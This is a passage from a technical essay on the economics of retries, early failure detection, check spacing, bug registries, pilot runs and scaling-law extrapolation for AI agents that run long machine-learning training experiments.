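| OpenHands, another version (Yang) | 5 | 27% | 79% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Iyengar) | 10 | 27% | 96% | 61% |

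The formula greatly overestimates the chance of success in every row, mainly because problems differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 27% could mean that the model has a 27% chance on each problem, or that it solves some problems easily and others almost never. In Iyengar's data, the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, so further attempts at those were mostly wasted.

Huang gives an example that fits the ten-hour run well. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 10% chance. The first attempt succeeds half the time. A first failure is evidence that the task is hard. Hard tasks make up 90% of these failures, so the second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. Two attempts complete 59% of the tasks, compared with 75% if every task had a 50% chance per attempt. If training runs vary as much as this, the 24-hour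 project has at most a 59% chance of success.

This selection effect makes each further success more expensive. Huang divided the extra spending on each attempt by the extra successes it brought. For OpenHands, each additional completed task cost $0.70 on the first attempt, $3.02 on the second, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. Another attempt is worth making only if a completed task is worth more than that attempt's cost per additional task. If each completed task is worth $5, the agent should stop after two attempts.

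Those prices cover tokens only. In the Athanor campaign, the average job cost about $24 in GPU time and tokens. At that price and with the success rates Huang measured, each additional success would cost about $40 on the first attempt, $150 on the second and $500 on the fourth. Research experiments may have quite different success rates, but the cost of the last few successes would rise in proportion to the cost of an attempt.

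Yang proposes another reason why retries disappoint. After a failure, the agent's context, the text that its language model reads before acting, still contains the failed attempt and may lead it to repeat the mistake. Yang calls this contamination. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and later ones with a lower probability p₁, then

P(success within R attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(R−1).

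With p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113, this gives the 81.2% that Verdent's developers reported for three attempts, where independent attempts would give 98.6%. But Yang chose p₁ to match the 81.2%, so the fit is not evidence for contamination, and differences in task difficulty could produce the same number. Yang accepts that explanation for USEagent and for the OpenHands version in the comparison, which started each retry afresh and still fell far short of the prediction. Huang's records also come from separate runs with no memory of earlier failures. Clearing the context may help, but it does not make attempts independent.

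An agent can sometimes learn from a failed attempt. For example, an agent guessing a code with b possible values needs b attempts on average if it forgets its wrong guesses, but only (b + 1)/2 if it never repeats one. Research agents rarely have a fixed list of options to eliminate, and the evidence on feedback is mixed. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied 252 failures by agents that write programs for robots. Within five retries, agents given feedback recovered from 85.3% of the failures, compared with 68.3% for agents that simply tried again. Feedback taken from a different failure worked about as well, and so did one fixed piece of advice per task. The benefit therefore seems to have come from general guidance, which the agents could have received before their first attempt. When an attempt takes ten hours, giving the guidance at the start could save a lot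 of time.

In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), agents received feedback from an evaluator and up to two retries per task. Some recovered, but most runs that needed a retry still failed. One reason may be that agents repeat faulty plans. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failures and found that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again.

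The success rate on the first attempt is a poor predictor of how much retries will help. Liu and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 32 attempts at arithmetic problems in base 7. It solved 8% of three-digit additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32, but it never solved a multiplication with seven or more digits. A larger model solved 14% of six-digit multiplications on the first attempt and 84% within 32. After one or two failures, an agent cannot easily tell whether more attempts would help. Running more attempts to find out is practical when each one takes seconds.

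Failures can also cluster across stages, so that some sessions go well throughout and others go badly. *Grounded Scaling* notes that the multiplicative model can then underestimate the chance of success. Suppose that 60% of sessions never fail and the rest fail half the time at every stage. The average success rate per stage is still 80%, but all ten stages succeed without retries about 60% of the time, rather than the 11% that the multiplicative model predicts. Retries add less in such a project because the good sessions succeed without them and the bad ones require many.

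None of these studies measured repeated attempts at long training runs, probably because collecting the data would be expensive. Their numbers do not apply directly to machine learning experiments. But the effect of varying difficulty should still apply, because it arises whenever some experiments are more likely to work than others.

### The half-life model

A well-known model predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task alone. It is based on data from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. METR recorded how long people took to complete 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

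The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these results in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that the agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute of the task, measured in the time a person would need. This chance is called the hazard rate. If the agent gets through each minute with probability q, it completes a task of t minutes with probability qᵗ. This is the multiplicative model with minutes in place of stages, and it can also be written as

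S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. The horizon acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model also predicts that an agent reaches 80% reliability on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% on tasks about one-seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of a quarter. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

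In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, revised this view after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k shows how the hazard changes. If k = 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail later. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds 35% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. On a task half as long, it succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 71%.

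The selection effect that makes retries disappointing could also explain this pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like Hamilton's can arise even if the hazard is constant within every task, as long as it is higher in some tasks than in others. Difficult tasks account for most early failures, so the average hazard appears to decline. A real decline within tasks can produce the same curve of success against task length, so the curve alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

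If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should then be shorter than its normal horizon by a factor of four. An analysis that Zhao cites found a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

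Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the hazard declines within a task. In the older of the two data releases, results for all five of the strongest models suggested that the hazard rises over at least part of the task. The newer release was less clear, and the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The conclusions also depend on assumptions that Zhao could not test with these data, such as that harder tasks are equally common at every length. The hazard could rise because errors build on one another, or because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Separating these explanations would require experiments on the same task at several lengths.

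Whichever curve is right, it doesn't account for the compute or time each retry takes. Its inputs are the time a person needs for the task and one or two numbers fitted to each agent. The success rates already include any mistakes the agent corrected during the task. METR lists loose resource limits as one way its tasks may differ from real work.

The half-life model predicts that an agent with a one-hour half-life has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person an hour, whether each test of its work takes ten seconds or is a ten-hour training run. If every attempt really had that chance and the agent noticed every failure, ten attempts with ten-second tests would take less than two minutes of testing, with a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded. With ten-hour tests, the agent could test only two attempts in 24 hours, for a 75% chance of success.

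## How much depends on noticing a failure early?

An agent with 24 hours can make only two ten-hour runs if it discovers each failure at the end. If it can recognise a failed run after one hour and stop it, the failure costs one hour instead of ten. Let c be the cost of a full run, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and f the fraction of the run that passes before the agent notices a failure. On average, (1 − p)/p attempts fail before one succeeds, and each failure costs fc. The expected cost to success is therefore

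c + fc(1 − p)/p.

Only the successful run has to finish, so a budget of B allows up to 1 + ⌊(B − c)/(fc)⌋ attempts. The table shows the effect for c = 10 hours, p = 0.5 and B = 24 hours.

| Agent notices a failure after | Expected time to success | Attempts in 24 hours | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 2 | 75% |
| 5 hours | 15 hours | 3 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 11 hours | 15 | over 99.9% |

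The last figure is too optimistic if some experiments are harder than others. In Huang's example of easy and hard tasks, 59% of the tasks are completed within two attempts and 90% within fifteen, so early detection still helps a lot.

Few checks catch every failure. If a check catches a share d of failures at a fraction f of the way through the run, and the rest run to the end, the average failure takes c(1 − d(1 − f)). A check that catches half of all failures after one hour lowers the expected time from 20 hours to 15.5. It also raises the chance of success within 24 hours from 75% to 89%, about as much as noticing every failure at the halfway point would.

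The agent also has to run the check on attempts that would have succeeded anyway, but this hardly matters if the check is quick. A one-second check before each ten-hour run saves time overall if it prevents more than one wasted run per 36,000 attempts.

These calculations apply to broken runs. If a run is sound but looks unpromising, the agent also has to consider that the result might still improve.

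### Checks that take seconds

The simplest check is a dry run of the program on one batch (a small group of training examples). It exposes missing packages, mismatched array sizes and other faults that cause crashes. If the dry run also evaluates and saves the model, it can expose a crash that would otherwise come after ten hours of training.

Programmers also often train a model repeatedly on one small batch. A working model should be able to memorise the batch, so its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, should fall sharply.

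*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) compared both methods with a library of 18 quick checks for models written in PyTorch, a machine learning framework. Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug, one at a time, into 191 models from design families not used to develop the library. A method scored only if it failed the altered model and passed the original.

| Method | Injected bugs found | Healthy models that failed |
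|---|---|---|
| Dry run of one training step | 0% | 0% |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| torchtest, an older set of checks | 40% | 24% |
| Monitoring the first 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |

Overfitting a batch mostly finds bugs that stop the model from learning. On the models used in development, it found 89% of the bugs that set the learning rate to zero, but none of those that made a model ignore its attention mask, which marks the parts of the input to leave out. It misses these because a model that ignores its mask can still memorise a batch.

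The torchtest2 library also tests how a model computes its outputs. For example, it replaces one item in a batch with a copy of another and checks that the outputs for the remaining items stay the same. This test exposed a bug in GCViT, an image-recognition model in a public library. The model's prediction for one image depended on which other images were in the batch. Loss and accuracy curves do not reveal this fault. Running all the checks took a median of one second per model.

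Some of the alarms on healthy models were justified. Gwardys inspected the 14 unseen models that failed with at least one of three random seeds. Eight of the alarms were correct, although some of these described harmless design choices. Five were false, and one came from the test set-up. An agent should therefore investigate an alarm before rewriting its code.

### Why do most silent errors lie outside the model?

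Real bugs are harder to catch than injected ones because few of them are in the model itself. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch problems that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow. Nine were silent bugs, and a test of the model could have found only three of them. The other six were in places such as data preparation and the calculation of accuracy. In a second collection, of 18 silent training errors, such a test could also have found only three. Gwardys could reproduce five of these six detectable bugs, and torchtest2 flagged all five. It could not have found the other 21 of the 27 silent bugs in the two collections.

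The second collection comes from *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which also traced 88 silent errors to their causes. User code and the training framework each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and the compiler 8%. Even the errors in user code were often outside the model. For example, one programmer forgot to clear the old gradients (the values used to update each weight) before computing new ones.

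A model's definition is a small part of the software that a training run uses. The data loader, the optimizer, the communication between GPUs, the compiler and the hardware drivers can all spoil a result. Many of their faults appear only with a particular dataset, environment or scale, so testing the model on one batch does not trigger them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes large-run failures that give no clear signal, including jobs that hang, training that gradually goes wrong and hardware that corrupts data.

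The proportions may differ for research agents. Of the 88 errors, 70 came from the issue pages of software repositories, where framework bugs are probably over-represented. An agent that writes a new training script for each experiment may have a larger share of errors in its own code.

### Checks during training

A loss curve can look normal while training is broken. In 2022, the AI company Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs. Several GPUs each held a copy of some small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A bug in the training software limited the size of updates on only one GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The developers noticed after ten days, while investigating another error.

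Ten days was about a tenth of the 3.5-month run, but the run had already used about 92,000 GPU-hours. The developers rescued the model by merging the copies, which took several more days. Delay also makes this kind of damage worse. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

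One way to catch such errors is to check invariants, rules that should hold throughout training. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) introduced an early tool of this kind, with rules based on common programming mistakes. TrainCheck, built by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, works out the rules automatically. It records short runs of programs known to work, finds patterns that always hold, and checks whether the new run follows them. One such pattern is that copies of a layer on different GPUs remain identical. The example programs can come from a library's tutorials, so an agent does not need a correct version of its own experiment. In the published tests, recordings of at most 100 steps on four GPUs were enough.

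The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one step of the fault taking effect. It caught the BLOOM bug in the third training step. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradients caught only two of the 20, both cases in which the model had stopped learning.

TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too soon because the program had miscalculated the number of steps, and another that left some weights out of the saved model. It tracks the model and the optimizer, but these two faults lay in ordinary numbers or variables inside a function, which it doesn't track. It also isn't designed to detect poor settings, such as a bad learning rate.

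*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker test for programs that divide training among several GPUs. The tool runs one training step on several GPUs and again on a single GPU, then compares the intermediate results. Rounding normally causes small differences, and TTrace estimates their expected size by repeating the single-GPU step with tiny random changes to the input. For the two bugs that the researchers plotted, the errors were about 100 times the size of a rounding error.

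TTrace found all 11 known bugs that the researchers had reproduced in two of Nvidia's training packages, Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, and three new ones. One known bug took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to make the loss curve differ from the correct curve by 3%. TTrace found it in 54 seconds. But TTrace supports only those two packages, needs a version of the model that fits on one GPU to compare against, and cannot find a mistake that both versions share.

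None of these tools can detect whether the agent has chosen the right experiment. In *RECLAIM*, agents often ran the wrong experiment or measured the wrong thing, and a run with either mistake can still satisfy every invariant.

### How often should an agent check or save?

Some checks, such as the 26-minute evaluations in Zhou and colleagues' campaign, are too slow to run at every step. An agent has to check often enough that it doesn't risk spending hours training a model that is already ruined, but not so often that checks take up much of its time.

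Zhao and colleagues derive the best spacing between checks for a process of n steps. Each step goes wrong with probability e, and a check takes the equivalent of c_v steps. The agent checks after every k steps. If the check fails, the agent returns to the last state that passed and repeats those k steps.

A block of k steps is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts at it on average. Each attempt costs k + c_v, and there are n/k blocks. The expected total cost is therefore

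T(k) = (n/k)(k + c_v)(1 − e)^(−k).

To find the minimum, we take the logarithm of T(k) and set its derivative with respect to k to zero. Writing β for −ln(1 − e), we get

−1/k + 1/(k + c_v) + β = 0,

which rearranges to k² + c_v k = c_v/β. The positive solution is

k* = ½(√(c_v² + 4c_v/β) − c_v).

If errors are rare and checks take little time or compute, this is close to √(c_v/e). The agent should check about half as often if each check takes four times as much time or compute, and about twice as often if errors become four times as frequent.

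For a 100-hour training run with a 1% chance of a silent fault each hour and a check that takes 26 minutes, the best interval between checks is about 6.4 hours.

| Hours between checks | Expected total time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 145 hours |
| 5 | 114 hours |
| 10 | 115 hours |
| 20 | 125 hours |
| 50 | 167 hours |
| 100 | 274 hours |

Checking every five hours takes almost the same total time as checking every ten, so a rough estimate of the error rate is enough to choose an interval. Checking only at the end more than doubles the expected time.

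Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra's 16-step chains of arithmetic. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the spacings between checks that they tried, those requiring the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted.

The formula assumes that the check is perfect and that errors are equally likely at every step. These assumptions fit random hardware faults better than bugs in code. A bug is usually present from the start, and the agent has to fix it before repeating the block. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues found that many silent errors take effect early in training, so it makes sense to run the first check within a few steps and space out the later ones.

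A similar square root appears in the Young–Daly rule for saving training checkpoints, which comes from papers that Young published in 1974 and Daly in 2006. A crash is obvious immediately, so the run loses only the work since the last save, which is half an interval on average. If saving takes s hours and a crash occurs every M hours on average, saving every k hours adds about

s/k + k/(2M)

hours to each hour of training. This is smallest when k = √(2sM). With a two-minute save and a crash every 100 hours, the best interval is about 2.6 hours. With a silent error, the agent loses the whole block because it learns of the error only at the next check. The second term becomes k/M, and the best spacing is √(c_v M), which matches the earlier approximation because M = 1/e.

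Checkpoints limit the damage from infrastructure faults. At Meta, these faults caused most of the 2,798 failed or retried jobs, which together took about a tenth of job time. Checkpoints do not protect a run from silent errors, because the agent may save the error along with the model. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues note that BLOOM's training checkpoints became invalid in this way. An agent should therefore keep the last checkpoint that passed a check, even after saving newer ones.

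Continuing from where a failure occurred does not always use less energy than starting again. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents with temporary failures during tasks like managing files and booking travel. They divided the energy used in all runs by the number of tasks completed correctly. After early failures, starting over used 22% less energy per correct task than continuing, partly because the agents that continued succeeded less often. After late failures, when there was more work to repeat, continuing used 24% less. The tasks did not involve training models, so the percentages may not apply to machine learning experiments. However, an agent with a damaged training run must also weigh the work it would repeat against the chance that a repaired run gives a correct result.

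### Meeting the same bug again

Noticing a failure early helps less if the agent makes the same mistake on the next attempt. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, August 2026) examined this problem in AIDE and ML-Master, two agents that solve data-science problems by tree search. Each node of the tree is a complete program, and the agent adds nodes by writing a new program, repairing a broken one or improving one that works. Only the attempt to repair a crashed program receives its error message, so the agent can make the same mistake elsewhere in the tree.

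In AIDE, 46% of programs hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run. In one run, the agent kept using an option that the installed version of a software package no longer accepted. This error spoiled 72 of the run's 74 programs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, had seen similar behaviour in AIDE a year earlier. Sometimes fixing one bug introduced a second, and fixing the second brought back the first. AIDE also ran programs that differed from earlier ones only in details such as variable names. MLE-bench, the set of data-science competitions, allows up to nine hours per program, so each of these reruns could waste that long without producing an error.

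Au and colleagues gave the agents a shared bug registry. After each crash, the system saves a short version of the error message and adds any repair that later works. It then lists banned code patterns and proven fixes in the instructions for every new program. The system also abandons a branch after a timeout or an empty log.

The researchers tested the registry on nine prediction tasks with tabular data. Each agent used the small model GPT-5-mini and ran ten times per task, with two hours on 22 processor cores per run. A gold medal means a score in the top 10% of the human leaderboard.

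| AIDE's results | Without registry | With registry |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that hit a known bug | 46% | 7.8% |
| Programs that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Average attempts to fix a bug | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Runs with a valid result | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Gold medals | 22 | 38 |

ML-Master, which already produced a valid result in every run, went from 18 gold medals to 29. Both agents improved their average score on six of the nine tasks.

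The registry saved less computing time than the drop in repeated bugs might suggest, because broken programs usually crashed early. AIDE produced 2,889 working programs with the registry and 2,464 without it, an increase of 17%. Part of the benefit came from known constraints that the system supplied before AIDE wrote any code, which let the first program work in 69% of runs, compared with 3% without the registry. An agent could collect some of this information, such as installed package versions, before its first experiment.

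The record is useful only if it includes the cause of a failure. In another test, Au and colleagues rewarded ML-Master for tuning its models' settings, which led it to write code that crashed. Its memory recorded that the code had failed but not why, and the agent kept trying variants of the same approach.

Repeated bugs would take far more time in long training runs if the agent noticed them only at the end. If each attempt took ten hours, AIDE would spend about 64 hours on the 6.43 attempts it needed to fix an average bug, compared with 14 hours on the 1.40 attempts it needed with the registry.

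## When can a small pilot stand in for the full run?

Quick checks and a bug registry reduce the time an agent loses to broken runs. They don't help when the code works but the idea is bad, which was the most common outcome in Ning and colleagues' trials. An agent can avoid spending ten hours on every bad idea by first running a pilot, a smaller or shorter version of the experiment, and doing the full run only for ideas that do well in it.

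A pilot can train for fewer steps, use a smaller model or use less data. These reductions multiply, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of training tokens. A model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs about a hundredth of the compute.

### How much does a pilot save?

Let p be the share of ideas that would succeed in a full run of cost c. A pilot of cost a passes a share t of the good ideas and rejects a share s of the bad ones. For each idea the agent pilots, the chance that it is good and gets a full run is pt, and the chance that it is bad and gets one anyway is (1 − p)(1 − s). The expected cost per success is therefore

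[a + (pt + (1 − p)(1 − s))c] / (pt).

Without a pilot, it is c/p. The table uses a ten-hour full run and a one-hour pilot. The good pilot passes 90% of good ideas and rejects 80% of bad ones (t = 0.9, s = 0.8). The weak pilot passes 60% of good ideas and rejects 50% of bad ones.

| Share of ideas that are good | No pilot | Good pilot | Weak pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 hours | 74 hours | 202 hours |
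| 20% | 50 hours | 24 hours | 52 hours |
| 50% | 20 hours | 14 hours | 22 hours |

The good pilot halves the compute needed when one idea in five is good. The weak pilot slightly increases it in every case, because it screens out 40% of the good ideas and still sends half of the bad ones to a full run.

Comparing the two costs shows that a pilot pays for itself only if

a/c < (1 − p)(s + t − 1).

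A pilot that passes ideas at random has s + t = 1, so it never saves time, however short it is. If one idea in five is good, the weak pilot saves time only if it takes less than 48 minutes, while the good pilot would still save time if it took five hours. A slower pilot can therefore be a sensible choice if it judges ideas better.

Pilots also raise the number of ideas the agent needs per success, from five when every idea gets a full run to about 5.6 with the good pilot and 8.3 with the weak one. This is usually worthwhile for agents because they can propose ideas quickly.

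### When does the ranking survive?

A small model will nearly always score worse than a large one, but this doesn't matter if the candidates rank in the same order at both sizes. The order can change even without noise, because some recipes gain more from extra compute than others. Suppose that loss exceeds the lowest achievable level by k × C^(−0.05) for recipe A and by 1.05k × C^(−0.06) for recipe B, where k is a constant and C is the run's compute as a multiple of the pilot's. B's excess loss is 5% higher in the pilot, but B overtakes A once C passes 1.05^100, or about 131. The pilot would therefore pick the better recipe for a run with 50 times its compute, but not for one with 1,000 times.

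Researchers often measure agreement between small and large runs by decision accuracy, the share of candidate pairs that both rank in the same order. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that this is a rescaled form of Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation. Guessing gives 50%. If the one-hour pilot in the example were equally good at passing good ideas and rejecting bad ones, it would need to be right only about 56% of the time to break even. But it must reach that accuracy on the comparisons the agent actually makes, which are often between nearly equal recipes.

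*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that someone has to check a pilot's predictions with larger experiments. An agent cannot find out whether a pilot is accurate enough by running more pilots instead. The cost formula does not include the larger experiments.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a research loop that consists entirely of short runs. An agent edits a single file containing a small language model and its training code, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, not counting start-up, and keeps the change only if the model predicts unseen text better. The agent may not change the evaluation code. The score, in bits per byte, does not depend on how the model splits text into tokens, so the agent can compare quite different designs. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in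 a night.

Karpathy ran a private version of the loop on a 12-layer model. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. At five minutes each, 700 consecutive runs would take 58 hours, so some were probably shorter or ran in parallel.

Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model in nanochat, his program for training small language models. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on eight H100s, which fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Testing all 700 ideas at full size would have taken about 11,300 GPU-hours, or nearly 60 days on the same eight GPUs. Testing them in five-minute runs on one GPU takes about 58 GPU-hours.

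The improvement is larger than the variation between runs. Karpathy ran the previous record's code seven times, and three runs fell short of GPT-2's score. With the agent's changes and about 8% less training data per parameter, five runs averaged higher than the best of those seven. But the leaderboard shows only the combined effect, so some of the 20 changes may have done nothing for the larger model. The two models also belong to the same family, and the larger is only twice as deep.

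The newsletter writer adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some improvements found on the small model in one session failed to replicate in the next, and that Karpathy called them "fragile". An agent that scores hundreds of changes on the same validation text will also pick some that improve the score only on that text.

Critics told Karpathy that the loop was little more than AutoML, the older practice of searching automatically for good designs and settings. Karpathy replied that an agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments, but agreed on the forum Hacker News that the agent tends to end up tuning settings unless it has more specific instructions. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. It then also added new components to the model, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours.

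### What does a five-minute limit reward?

A run with a time limit T completes T/τ training steps, where τ is the time per step. A change can improve the score by making each step more useful or by making steps faster, so that more of them fit.

The second route mattered when the software company Red Hat ran autoresearch for 24 hours on an H100. The agent tried 198 changes, kept 29 and reduced the error by 2.3%. One of its main findings was that the number of steps mattered most. The agent cut the batch size from 128 examples to 96 and stopped combining several batches into one update. The extra updates repeatedly helped more than using a larger model, which learns more per step but takes longer to run each one. In the session that adlrocha describes, the biggest single gain came from halving the batch size.

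Which change works best also depends on the GPU, because a change that saves time on one GPU may not on another. In Red Hat's tests, the same starting code completed 943 steps in five minutes on an H100 and 384 on the older A100. The error was 11% higher on the A100, a difference nearly five times the gain the agent found in a day.

Favouring speed is reasonable, since full runs take time too. One of nanochat's full-size records cut the total time by about 4%, mainly by switching to eight-bit arithmetic, which makes each step slightly worse but much faster. However, the best balance between the number and quality of steps changes with the length of the run and the size of the model. For example, a small batch gives a noisy estimate of how to adjust the weights. That is good enough early in training, when almost any sensible update helps, but it can hold the model back later.

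A small pilot can lead to the wrong batch size for the full run. Karpathy tuned nanochat's batch size to about half a million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. An agent that tunes batch size in five-minute runs is therefore likely to move it in the wrong direction for a large model.

The small run can still be useful if the agent knows how the best setting changes with scale. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for nanochat, gives the rule

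B = B₀ × (D/D₀)^0.383,

where B₀ is the best batch size for the 12-layer model, D₀ is the number of tokens it trains on, and D is the number for the larger model. By this rule, a run with about six times as many tokens needs twice the batch size. Researchers call this hyperparameter transfer. (A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the batch size or the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.) Another approach is to rewrite the model's equations so that the best values stay the same at every size.

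A commenter on Hacker News raised a similar worry that a coarse number format could be faster for five minutes and then stop the model from improving further. Another suggested extrapolating each run's learning curve and giving some rejected candidates more time.

### Choosing training data with small models

Much of the evidence on pilots concerns training data, because developers must choose a dataset before their most expensive run. Some of this evidence supports using small pilots. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models of 57 million and 760 million parameters across many datasets. A dataset that lowered the small model's loss on a task generally lowered the large model's too, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The results generally matched more closely when the models being compared were closer in size.

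In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models, all trained with the same hyperparameters, could correctly rank 23 datasets for training larger models. They tuned the larger models' hyperparameters separately for each dataset, as developers normally do. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters and the largest model had a billion. The project needed more than 20,000 training runs.

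With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. If the scores follow a normal distribution at both sizes, 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%. For some kinds of text, the correlation was close to zero or negative. A developer who trained large models on only the top few datasets from the small runs could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset.

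The ranking of datasets could reverse even at the same model size. On a 125-million-parameter model, the public dataset DCLM beat a version with stricter removal of duplicates. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate slightly, the stricter version won on both loss and benchmark scores. An agent that tried only one of these learning rates would have been confident in its ranking, whichever rate it used.

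A single training step shows why. If g is the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the validation loss, H the matrix that describes how the validation loss curves, and η the learning rate, one step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η g_val·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The first term measures how well the training data matches the validation data. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh a real difference in data quality.

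Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. These models perform poorly, but they rank datasets much better. The correlation rose above 0.92, which corresponds to ranking about 88% of pairs correctly under the same assumption. With a one-hour pilot and a ten-hour full run, both accuracies would be well above the break-even point. So far, the method has been shown to work only for models that see each example once, and it may not hold for models far larger than a billion parameters.

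The choice of score matters too. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared models of 4 to 90 million parameters with models of a billion, using models from *DataDecide* (2025) that were trained on 25 datasets. At the small sizes, benchmark accuracy is noisy or no better than guessing, and loss on general text predicts later performance poorly. *DataDecide* found that the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer is usually at least as good a predictor as accuracy. This probability can rise before the model starts to choose the right answer, so it shows progress that accuracy misses. Closer to full size, accuracy tends to become the better predictor. Wang and colleagues caution that the *DataDecide* models all share one training configuration, so its rankings may not hold after tuning.

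A pilot can also predict the full run's average result without predicting its individual results. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained models to learn the direction of cause and effect in artificial worlds. One set-up led to many more reversed answers than the control at both 25 million and a billion parameters. But of the 17 worlds that the small model reversed, the large one reversed only 6, about as many as expected by chance. Results for individual worlds correlated at 0.87 between seeds of the small model, but at 0.08 between the two sizes. Repeating the pilot would have made the small model's answers look reliable, even though they did not carry over to the large model.

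### How far can a scaling law extrapolate?

An agent can also run pilots at several sizes and extend the trend. The usual formula for a language model's loss, a scaling law, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which no amount of scale removes. The agent estimates E, A, B, α and β from small runs, then puts in the size of the full run.

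Estimates from small runs have misled developers before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of data, and developers trained several early large models on too little data as a result. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details that affect small models most, such as how the researchers counted parameters and tuned hyperparameters.

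Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning is the main reason small runs have a bad reputation. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 configurations at each size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

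Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An agent that tries four configurations would therefore find one that good 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. If it compares two designs after a few runs of each, it may pick the one whose settings happened to be better.

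Thorough tuning is practical on small models because training compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. By Lourie and colleagues' figures, one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. An agent could try 256 configurations at 34 million parameters with a quarter of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

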